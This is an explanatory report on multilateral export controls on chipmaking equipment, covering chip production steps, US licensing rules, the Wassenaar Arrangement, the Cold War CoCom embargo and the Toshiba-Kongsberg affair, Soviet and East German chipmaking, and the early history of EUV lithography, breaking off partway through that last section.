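# Multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment: trust between allies and domestic alternatives in excluded countries

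## How chipmaking equipment is made and controlled

Under multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment, several governments agree to restrict sales of the machines that turn silicon wafers into computer chips, and each applies the restrictions itself. The main target today is China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan want to keep Chinese companies from producing the most advanced chips, which are needed for artificial intelligence and modern weapons. They can try to do this because a handful of companies in those three countries make most of the machines. Western governments ran a comparable embargo against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

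If a government forbids its companies to sell chipmaking machines to a country but an ally's companies keep selling them there, the government loses money and achieves little, so the allies have to trust each other. A country that can no longer buy the machines also has a strong reason to learn to build them.

The world market for chipmaking equipment reached $136.2 billion in 2025, 13 percent more than the year before, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The market is concentrated, with ASML, a Dutch company, taking $27.5 billion, about a fifth. The rest of the top five were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

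### One cycle of production

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), published on ASML's website, describes the steps for each layer. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another tool, called a track, coats the film with photoresist, a substance that reacts to light. The lithography machine then shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist. In the more common type of resist, the parts struck by light become soluble and wash away.

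An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film below, using gases (dry etching) or chemical baths (wet etching), while the remaining resist protects everything else. An ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which creates the transistors. Cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist, polishing tools flatten the surface, and measuring tools check the result before the next layer goes on.

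According to Li, a chip goes through this process hundreds of times, and production involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months. A plant that lacks any one of these tools cannot finish a wafer. A government that controls one of them can therefore stop production at an entire plant, and a country that wants to be self-sufficient has to replace them all.

The table below lists the main suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated the country shares for deposition, lithography, dry etching and polishing from companies' reported revenue for 2024. The shares for resist coating and for wet etching and cleaning come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which used industry data from about 2021. Some of the company names for ion implanters come from GII Research and MarketPublishers' *Global Ion Implantation Equipment for Semiconductors Market Growth 2025-2031*,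 and some of those for measurement come from The Information Network. All three companies sell market studies.

| Tool | Leading suppliers | Share of world sales by suppliers' country |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Resist coating (for DUV and EUV) | Tokyo Electron, Screen (Japan) | Japan 96% |
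| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron, Hitachi (Japan); AMEC, NAURA (China) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US); Nissin, Sumitomo (Japan) | Axcelis alone 21% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) | Japan 72%, US 16% |
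| Polishing | Applied Materials (US); Ebara (Japan); Hwatsing (China) | US 60% |
| Measurement | KLA, Applied Materials (US); ASML (Netherlands) | no figure |

No country leads in every category of equipment. American companies are strong in almost every category except lithography and resist coating, where chip plants depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. Chinese companies have a foothold in dry etching and deposition, but CSET puts their share below 1 percent in atomic layer deposition, the most precise kind of deposition. It also finds that they made hardly any gains in lithography between 2019 and 2024.

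CSET warns that market shares like these lag behind what engineers can already do. A supplier's nationality is also not always obvious: Lin lists Mattson Technology among the American suppliers, while CSET counts it as Chinese because a Beijing investor bought it in 2016. A country can also hold a high share without controlling a chokepoint. Japanese companies sell 88 percent of the machines that move wafers around a plant, but these are fairly simple, and several other countries could expand production. Austria's EV Group and Germany's SUSS MicroTec together make almost all tools for bonding wafers, which received little attention in the early US controls.

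### Lithography and multi-patterning

Lithography determines how small the transistors on a chip can be. A formula from textbook optics gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one printed line to the centre of the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather and focus. The factor k stands for everything else in the process, and for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. Engineers can print finer lines by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture or lowering k towards this limit.

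The oldest machines still in wide use print simple chips with light of 365 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). More advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser. In a dry machine, which has air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture reaches about 0.93, and the formula gives a limit of 52 nm. An immersion machine fills that gap with water, which bends light more strongly than air does. This raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nm with the same laser. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which glass absorbs, so they have mirrors instead of lenses. The standard model has an aperture of only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength lowers the limit to about 10 nm. In practice, production processes stay somewhat above these limits.

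Fewer companies make the more advanced lithography machines. In the data Lin uses, Nikon has 43 percent of the market for dry ArF machines and 9 percent of the market for immersion machines, and ASML has the rest of both markets. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China.

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 36 nm by multi-patterning. An immersion machine cannot print lines 40 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, in one exposure, because it needs a spacing of at least 72 nm. Engineers divide the lines between two masks, each with lines 80 nm apart. They print and etch one set, coat the wafer again, and print the other set into the gaps, shifted by 40 nm. With four masks they could reach a spacing of 20 nm. Another method uses spacers. A deposition tool coats the sides of each printed line, and an etching tool then removes the line itself, leaving the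 two side walls as finer lines.

Using several exposures per layer takes more time and lowers yield. Electronics360's *Fundamentals of lithography* (2022) explains that each pattern needs its own mask. Each extra exposure also occupies an expensive machine and may be slightly misaligned. Suppose, for illustration, that each exposure succeeds on 99 percent of chips and that a design has ten demanding layers. About 90 percent of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, but only about 67 percent survive with four, because there are forty chances to fail instead of ten.

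Multi-patterning makes it hard for governments to separate harmless machines from sensitive ones. Lin notes widespread reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used DUV machines to produce "7-nanometre" chips (a trade name, not the measurement of any particular part of the chip). Because the technique uses more rounds of deposition and etching instead of shorter-wavelength light, chipmakers can get around a control on lithography alone. The US rules also cover deposition and etching tools.

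### Licences and lists

Most export controls require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and officials decide on each application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show a special reason to approve. Two governments can therefore have the same licence requirement while one approves most sales and the other almost none.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank, describes what can trigger a licence requirement under US law. A control list names goods, software and technology by their technical properties. An end-user list names customers. The US version, the Entity List, includes the Chinese technology company Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker NAURA. End-use controls apply to goods that would not otherwise need a licence if the buyer will use them for a purpose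 named in the rules. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department added the production of advanced chips in China to those purposes, defining "advanced" as logic chips of 16 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nm or below and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. It has since changed the definition. Controls on services restrict what people do, so an American engineer or company needs a licence to support advanced chip production in China even if no American product is involved.

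Controls on services matter because chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers after they are sold. A government that restricts this servicing can affect machines already installed in the buyer's plant. Such restrictions also damage the supplier's reputation. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress, cites a House committee's complaint in 1983 that foreign buyers had come to regard American firms as unreliable, especially for large projects that depend on long-term servicing and spare parts.

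Allied governments have fewer of these powers. CSIS found that they can usually put a machine on a national control list, and that the Dutch and Japanese governments did so in 2023. The European Union and its member states have no equivalent of the Entity List. Japan's end-user list covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. With the partial exception of Taiwan, no ally has controls on advanced chipmaking that apply to China as a whole. When Washington asks an ally to match a US rule, the ally may therefore have to reach the same result by other means or pass a new law.

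### When a foreign machine falls under US law

The US government also claims jurisdiction over some machines that companies build and sell entirely outside the United States. Under *Part 734* of the export regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, this claim can rest on either the parts inside a machine or the technology used to make it.

Whether US parts bring a foreign-made item under US export controls depends on the de minimis threshold. The official formula, reproduced on the trade regulation website CustomsMobile, divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the foreign-made item and multiplies by 100. Controlled content means parts that would themselves need a US licence for the destination, so ordinary screws and cables do not count.

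If a company outside the United States sells a $10 million etching machine containing $2 million of controlled American parts, those parts make up 20 percent of its value. Under the usual threshold of 25 percent, the machine stays outside US export law, and the seller needs permission only from its own government. Under a threshold of 0 percent, US law would cover the machine even if it contained only one controlled part worth $100. A manufacturer just above the 25 percent threshold can avoid US law by replacing a few components, but with a zero threshold it has to find and replace every controlled American part.

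The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for the few countries under the strictest US restrictions. It is zero for specified goods, including certain immersion lithography machines that the buyer will use to make advanced chips. The zero threshold for these machines does not apply if the country that first exports them has put them on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024.

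According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese consultancy, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on whether specified American technology, software or equipment was used to make a product, while the de minimis calculation depends on the product's share of American content. The FDPR has eleven versions. The most relevant here took effect with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and covers companies whose Entity List entries are marked Footnote 5.

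An etching machine with no American parts can also fall under US law. This can happen if its maker's plant relies on test equipment that is the product of specified American technology, and the customer is a Chinese chip plant with the Footnote 5 mark. As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains, the rule applies only if both the product and the end user meet its conditions. The machine meets the product condition if its type is on the relevant part of the US control list, because the regulation counts test equipment among the essential equipment of a plant. The end-user condition is met if the seller knows who the customer is. When both conditions are met, the seller must apply to Washington for a licence. If the customer had no such mark, this version of the rule would not apply.

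The rule also covers machines that contain a chip made with American equipment, and CSIS concludes that practically every chip in the world is made with such equipment. The rule's scope is therefore nearly unlimited in principle, and whom it affects depends on the exemptions. TIMEWELL notes that the versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment exempt shipments from Japan.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

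The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is the standing forum for agreeing on such controls. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, according to *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security. Members keep a common list of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. To add a machine, a member proposes an entry, technical experts discuss its wording, and all members must consent. Each government then writes the entry into its own law and makes its own decisions on licence applications.

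Items can be added about once a year, and CSIS estimates that a new entry can take up to three years even in good conditions. Members' commitments are political, not legally binding. The founding document rules out measures against any particular state or group of states, so the list cannot name China. Since 2022, Russian vetoes have blocked new entries for emerging technologies.

The list is still useful because it gives dozens of governments the same technical definitions and sets a minimum level of control. Members may control more than the list requires, alone or in small groups. Casey uses "multilateral" for regimes like Wassenaar, which any state may ask to join if it accepts the conditions, and "plurilateral" for closed groups of states with similar interests. A plurilateral group can move faster and single out a country. But it has no permanent staff or regular meetings unless its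 members set them up, and suppliers outside the group can still sell.

### Why one supplier country cannot succeed alone

Backfilling occurs when a company takes over sales that a foreign rival has lost to export controls. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker in country C buys 100 machines a year at $10 million each, half from a company in country A and half from a company in country B. The two models do the same job. Government A then forbids its company to sell to country C. The company in B builds 45 more machines and, with its rival gone, raises its price by 5 percent.

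| | Machines C receives | A's sales to C | B's sales to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell | 100 | $500 million | $500 million |
| A stops, B backfills | 95 | 0 | $997.5 million |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer targeted by the control ends up with only five fewer machines and pays slightly more for the rest, while the company in A loses $500 million in sales. If both companies spend 15 percent of their sales on research, the research budget of the company in A shrinks by $75 million a year and that of its competitor in B grows by almost as much.

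An agreement between A and B to stop selling is the obvious remedy, but it is fragile. In the same example, if complete denial is worth $700 million a year to each government in added security, and sales count as pure gain, both do better if both stop ($700 million each) than if both sell ($500 million each). But if only one stops, the other gets $997.5 million by selling alone, so each is tempted to break the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If denial is worth $1.2 billion to each, that temptation disappears, but each government still needs to trust that the other will stop, because stopping alone means giving up $500 million for almost nothing. Real profits are only a fraction of sales, so the true temptation is smaller, but the incentives have the same structure.

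How easily suppliers in other countries can backfill, or replace, sales blocked by export controls depends on the tool. Only ASML sells EUV machines. In immersion lithography, Nikon has 9 percent of the market and would struggle to replace ASML quickly. American and Japanese companies both sell dry etching tools in volume, so a control by one country alone would be much easier to backfill. Casey observes that even a partly backfilled control can raise the buyer's costs by reducing supply. US officials have not considered this enough. After the October 2022 rules, one told Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effect over time unless other countries joined. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she had to make sure China could not simply buy from Japan, Korea or Europe.

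### What the partners have to trust each other on

Partners must be confident that nobody else will make the sales they block. Governments can compare their control lists, but they make the decisive choices when they grant or refuse individual licences, and those choices easily arouse suspicion. Casey quotes the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf, who said that American and foreign companies each think the other side is favoured, although he had never really seen such favouritism himself.

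They must also believe that the costs are shared. The same rule can hurt one partner far more than another. If C buys 40 percent of the B company's output and 10 percent of the A company's, the same ban cuts off four times as large a share of the B company's output. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) stresses that China is the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that lost sales there leave less money for research. The association represents American chip companies and has an interest in the argument, but the mechanism is the same as in the example. Good measurements are scarce. A survey of older studies that Casey cites put the direct losses from US export controls anywhere between 0.007 and 0.2 percent of US output, a nearly thirtyfold range, so governments negotiate without knowing how large the losses are.

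Allies must also trust each other with technology. Their toolmakers buy each other's components and rely on each other's designs, which can reach the excluded country through resale if one ally enforces its controls weakly. This dependence also gives the country that supplies a component power over its ally. The company in the de minimis example bought $2 million of American parts, and its sales came under US law when Washington changed the threshold. A company that fears this will look for parts elsewhere. A 2007 report by the US Defense Department, which Casey discusses, found that strict controls on satellite technology had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build their own space industries, though some analysts dispute the finding. The exception for immersion machines gives allies another way to avoid US control. If a government puts the machine on its own control list,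 the machine is exempt from the zero threshold, and that government's officials again decide on those sales unless another US rule applies.

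## The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

From 1949 the United States and its allies jointly restricted what their companies could sell to the Soviet Union and its partners. They coordinated the restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris until 1994. Despite its name, CoCom was a plurilateral group. Its control lists included computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machines and power-generating equipment.

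### How CoCom decided

British and French officials led the first negotiations, alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. According to Casey, US officials preferred this arrangement because they thought it more likely to succeed. By January 1950 nine countries had agreed on lists of goods to control. CoCom later grew to seventeen members: most of NATO, Japan and, from 1989, Australia.

CoCom's members never signed a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. The members kept it secret until 1953, when the US government revealed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were doing too little. They never published the lists, so historians had to reconstruct them by comparing national regulations. The secrecy let governments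 deny that they were taking part, which protected them from critics at home and from Soviet retaliation.

Mastanduno explains in *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a 2025 Texas National Security Review podcast, that CoCom's members agreed to meet weekly and changed the lists only if every member consented. Each government wrote the agreed controls into its own law and enforced them itself, since CoCom had no power to punish anyone. Exports of the most sensitive goods also needed CoCom's approval. If a West German company wanted to sell a highly controlled computer to Moscow, its government had to ask CoCom for a "general exception", which any other member could block.

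The veto addressed the fear of backfilling, because a company could not legally take over a rival's lost sale of such a computer unless the rival's government agreed. At the meetings, each government also learned what the others were refusing to sell, so it could judge whether its own losses were worthwhile.

The United States used the veto more than any other member, but it also asked for the most exceptions. During the détente of the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, exceptions rose into the thousands a year. For example, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. Lind and Mastanduno find that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the rules altogether.

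### Disagreements over how much to control

American policymakers often favoured a total embargo that would slow the whole Soviet economy. US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952, a loss the country could absorb because it depended little on exports. Western Europe depended on them more, and its governments generally wanted to control only goods with a clear military purpose.

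The Korean War temporarily brought the United States and its European allies together in 1950. A year later, Congress passed a law denying US aid to countries that did not embargo strategic goods. By the mid-1950s, the European members had pushed through shorter lists of embargoed goods for the Soviet bloc. A related body, ChinCom, ran the embargo on China, which ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes as much stricter and intended to punish China for its part in the Korean War.

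The dispute returned when US officials began to worry less about products than about the ability to make them. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended that export controls focus on design and manufacturing know-how. A country that learns to make computers no longer has to buy them, and the same reasoning applies to chipmaking equipment. But civilian and military factories use much of the same know-how, so the new approach widened the controls. Bucy's group even wanted to restrict ordinary commercial computers, arguing that using them would prepare Soviet society for more advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington urged its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, although shops all over the world sold them.

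Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls in response to events such as the trial of a Soviet dissident and the crisis in Poland. European governments objected that the United States was presenting foreign policy aims as matters of national security. Allies that had accepted a list of military goods could not know what it would want to add after the next crisis. Companies complained that they could not rely on contracts.

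### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved milling machines, which cut metal into precise shapes. The Soviet navy wanted them to make smoother propellers, so that its submarines would be quieter. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Techmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB, approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine. The electronics company Toshiba owned 50.8 percent of Toshiba Machine. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but according to Lind and Mastanduno it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules.

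The deal of April 1981 covered four machines for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers nine metres across by moving along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied propeller design software, a five-year service agreement and the computers that controlled the machines. Two of the machines were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. In a second deal that year, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

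CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a different model with only two, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its computers were for that simpler model. Both ministries approved the exports. The machines actually had five axes, and Toshiba Machine disguised them as drilling machines. The other CoCom members could not veto the exports because nobody asked them for an exception.

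In one account of the discovery, an employee of the Japanese trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by an unnamed intelligence officer, describes what followed. US officials first confronted Japan in the first half of 1986, and Tokyo denied the allegations. In December a senior Pentagon official, Fred Iklé, returned with better evidence, but the Japanese government used information from Toshiba to reject it. The Americans presented their case at a CoCom meeting in Paris in January 1987. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan did so only after the American press picked up the story in April. Japan admitted the violation between May and July.

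Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of reporters. Both houses voted for sanctions, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington to try to prevent them. One proposal would have banned Toshiba's products, including televisions and computers, from the United States for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions and argued in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the problem went beyond these two companies.

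The affair spread to chipmaking in August 1987, when US intelligence agencies reported strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. This threatened the company's main defence, that it had known nothing about its subsidiary's sales. According to congressional sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*, Toshiba had sold a complete chip factory to Czechoslovakia in 1979 and a more advanced production line to East Germany in 1986. The Japanese government denied any wrongdoing. In August 1988 Congress passed a trade law that for three years, with some exceptions, banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and excluded both parent companies from US government contracts.

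Japan and Norway also imposed penalties. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. A Japanese court convicted the company and two executives in March 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. US officials noted in talking points from the CIA's archive (1987) that neither country's penalties had been adequate for the offence and that both had since strengthened their laws. Japan also revised its export-control procedures.

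Estimates of the sale's damage to the US Navy varied widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba claimed in the Los Angeles Times (*Toshiba*) that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the same purpose. If so, the Japanese machines helped the Soviets less than Congress assumed.

The affair showed how much CoCom's members relied on ministries they could not inspect. The Japanese government took about a year to accept the American evidence, partly because it trusted the company under suspicion. In Norway, the government owned the suspected company, and the police found that trade ministry officials had destroyed important documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, the police also suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, but only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for help.

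One violation also made the next easier to justify. Toshiba Machine had the French sales as a precedent, and French officials defended them partly by claiming that CoCom did not work well anyway. Congress punished the Norwegian company even though Norway had investigated before Japan did. Other governments therefore had little reason to look closely at their own exporters.

### Why the Soviet Union copied Western chips

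In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. The CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), a hobbyist's article quoting the historian Chris Miller, describes how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, examined it under a microscope with his engineers and told them to copy it.

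Copying saved Soviet engineers from working out which designs would succeed, but it kept them behind. Suppose American companies double the number of transistors on a chip every two years, and copying a chip takes four years. If Soviet engineers start with a chip of 1,000 transistors, the Americans are selling one with 4,000 by the time the copy is ready. By the time they have copied that one, the newest American chip has 16,000. The delay remains four years, but the difference grows from 3,000 transistors to 12,000. Faster copying would shorten the delay but not eliminate it, because the work cannot start until the original exists.

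Engineers can also learn little about how to manufacture a chip by examining a finished one. They can trace its circuits under a microscope, but they cannot see which temperatures, gases and cleaning steps give a good yield. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller emphasises scale as well. Unlike Soviet chipmakers, American companies sold to a huge civilian market, which paid for more research, and could use low-cost labour in Southeast Asia and technical expertise in Europe and Japan.

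In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worked on this worldwide. Some sixty of them were based at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. They planted people in Western firms, bribed customs officials and created dummy companies. Jan Herring, a CIA official, estimated in 1982 that the Soviet Union had illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and producing microelectronics. American and West German firms also directly helped Soviet engineers build their most advanced chip plant.

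The Pentagon used documents from a Soviet defector to estimate the effect of all this, and concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But the American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA estimate of 8–9 years, and the two agencies also disagreed about the causes of the lag.

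### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany made one of the most ambitious attempts to produce domestic alternatives. Its machine builders were losing export sales because their electronics were outdated, and on 11 February 1986 the Politburo decided to develop a one-megabit memory chip, which could store about a million binary digits. The government gave the task to a research centre in Dresden and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena.

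Jungle World, a German weekly newspaper, reports that East German engineers studied chip designs from Siemens and Toshiba but could not use them, because the designs did not fit the country's technology and factories. Zeiss and a Dresden company, Elektromat, had to develop much of the equipment themselves, including electron-beam writers, coating machines and ion-beam etchers. They had working samples in less than three years.

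On 12 September 1988, Zeiss presented the chip to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* (2024) reports that employees had swapped it for a similar component shortly before the ceremony, and that one of them kept the original.

The samples proved that the engineers could make a megabit chip, but according to DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*, each one would have cost a hundred times as much as Toshiba's equivalent, which had already been in mass production for two years. Toshiba was by then developing a four-megabit chip, and in July 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that IBM was starting to produce four-megabit chips in West Germany.

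Low output and low yield together can easily produce such a cost difference. Consider two hypothetical plants that each cost $100 million a year to run and fit 200 chips on a wafer. The same arithmetic applies to any plant with high fixed costs.

| | Wafers a year | Yield | Working chips | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, experienced plant | 500,000 | 60% | 60 million | $1.67 |
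| Small, new plant | 30,000 | 10% | 600,000 | $167 |

The small plant has one-sixth of the yield and processes about one-seventeenth as many wafers, so each working chip costs a hundred times as much. Higher yields would have solved only part of East Germany's problem, because it also needed enough customers to keep a large plant busy, and by 1988 buyers outside the bloc could get the same chip from Toshiba.

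### Was it the embargo or central planning?

In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a Hoover Institution History Lab study, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) argue that central planning held the Soviet Union back more than the embargo did. They point out that the technology gap persisted even though the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later. In 1978, US officials refused fewer than 5 percent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union. In their view, getting the machines was easier than developing the expertise to use them. Running a modern computing centre in 1985 required hardware and software engineers, analysts, managers and teachers, and the Soviet system was poor at training such people and letting them share what they knew. The state centralised research and guarded its results, while American companies, universities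 and government agencies shared far more with one another.

The comparison of the two periods is weaker than it looks. American technology was advancing quickly during the 1970s, so the Soviet Union could have gained something from easier trade even though the gap stayed constant. The low refusal rate leaves out companies that never applied because they expected to be turned down. If the Pentagon was right that the American lead halved while the KGB was stealing technology on a large scale, access to Western technology did make a difference.

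Other writers give the embargo more credit. Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study Lind and Mastanduno regard as authoritative, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and his figure is well below the Pentagon's later estimate of a 10–12 year lead in the mid-1970s. ChinaTalk makes the strongest claim, that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". The CIA was much more sceptical at the time, because Washington often failed to get other suppliers to join its controls and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

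The two explanations are hard to separate because the embargo and central planning made each other worse. A legal buyer of a complex machine can usually get training, spare parts and servicing, while a smuggler gets only the machine. Levin and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often obtained finished products without what it needed to operate and maintain them. The embargo may therefore have caused some of the poor use of Western technology that they attribute to planning. East German engineers had to spend years building tools that a Western chipmaker could have ordered from a supplier, but it was the planned economy that left them without a large, competitive electronics industry to sell to.

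Lind and Mastanduno conclude that well-coordinated controls plausibly delayed the Soviet Union, but that its economic inefficiency was perhaps the most important factor. This is the most convincing reading, because the embargo made Western technology slower and more expensive to get, while central planning limited what Soviet industry could do even with the machines it bought or stole. The same controls could therefore have less effect on a country whose companies are better at learning from foreign technology.

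### The end of CoCom

By the early 1990s, US allies and American businesses were calling for looser controls on trade with the East. After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members dissolved the committee in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later and included Russia, which had been a target of CoCom's embargo as part of the Soviet Union.

Wassenaar still required members to agree unanimously on the control lists, as CoCom had, but dropped the veto over individual sales. Members only have to report transfers and refusals to each other. According to Levin and colleagues, members have not agreed on how to respond to violations.

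CoCom let a government block an ally's sale of a highly controlled machine by refusing to approve an exception. Under Wassenaar, a government that opposes such a sale has to persuade the ally to refuse the licence or, as Washington has increasingly done, claim that its own law covers the machine.

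## How EUV lithography was developed jointly and withheld from China, 1997–2019

In 2018, American officials wanted to stop ASML from selling an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government had already licensed the sale, and the officials found no US rule that would let them forbid it. They had to persuade the Dutch government instead, and ASML never shipped the machine.

The United States had to persuade only the Dutch government to withhold EUV machines from China, because only the Dutch company ASML could build them. ASML's monopoly grew partly out of a research programme that American chipmakers and US government laboratories began in 1997. ASML was allowed to join, but its Japanese competitors were not.

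### The EUV LLC consortium

EUV lithography has Japanese as well as American roots. Hiroo Kinoshita, who worked for the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, was the first to focus EUV light into images, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, an article from the international optics society SPIE. His audience was highly sceptical when he reported the result in 1986. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history published by CSET (VerWey, 2024), describes how researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California took up this work and proposed a lithography system in 1988. Two other US Department of Energy laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, joined the research. Diefendorff (2000) reported in *Extreme Lithography* that the scientists drew on technology they had developed for the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, spy satellites and the Hubble Space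 Telescope.

Budget cuts at the Department of Energy threatened to end the EUV research in 1996. Intel, then the leading maker of microprocessors, paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 it founded the Extreme Ultraviolet Limited Liability Company (EUV LLC) with two other American chipmakers, AMD and Motorola. Other US companies could join for at least $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). The members promised the three laboratories $250 million over three years, enough to cover the cost of their EUV research. The programme ran for six years, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008), and spent more than $270 million in total, according to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*.

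In return, the members gained access to more than a hundred government researchers, the rights to everything the programme invented, and the right of first refusal on the resulting machines. Hacker points out that companies in such partnerships usually get only a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the laboratory free to license the same invention to their competitors. EUV LLC's members instead owned the inventions and could decide who else used them.

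The US government kept some control over the inventions. The Department of Energy could use them for defence without paying royalties. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress, describes the department's standard contract for such partnerships. The contract let the department require a company to license an invention to others in exceptional circumstances, such as to meet health or safety needs. It also had to state conspicuously that US export controls applied to the results.

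### Why ASML could join and Nikon and Canon could not

The founding members made chips, so they needed an equipment company to turn the research into a machine they could buy. The obvious candidates were the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which according to Schacht and McLoughlin had 50 percent and 29 percent of the world market for lithography machines at the time. ASML had 10 percent, and all the American suppliers together had less than 10 percent. By January 1998 EUV LLC was negotiating licences with several equipment makers, including Nikon.

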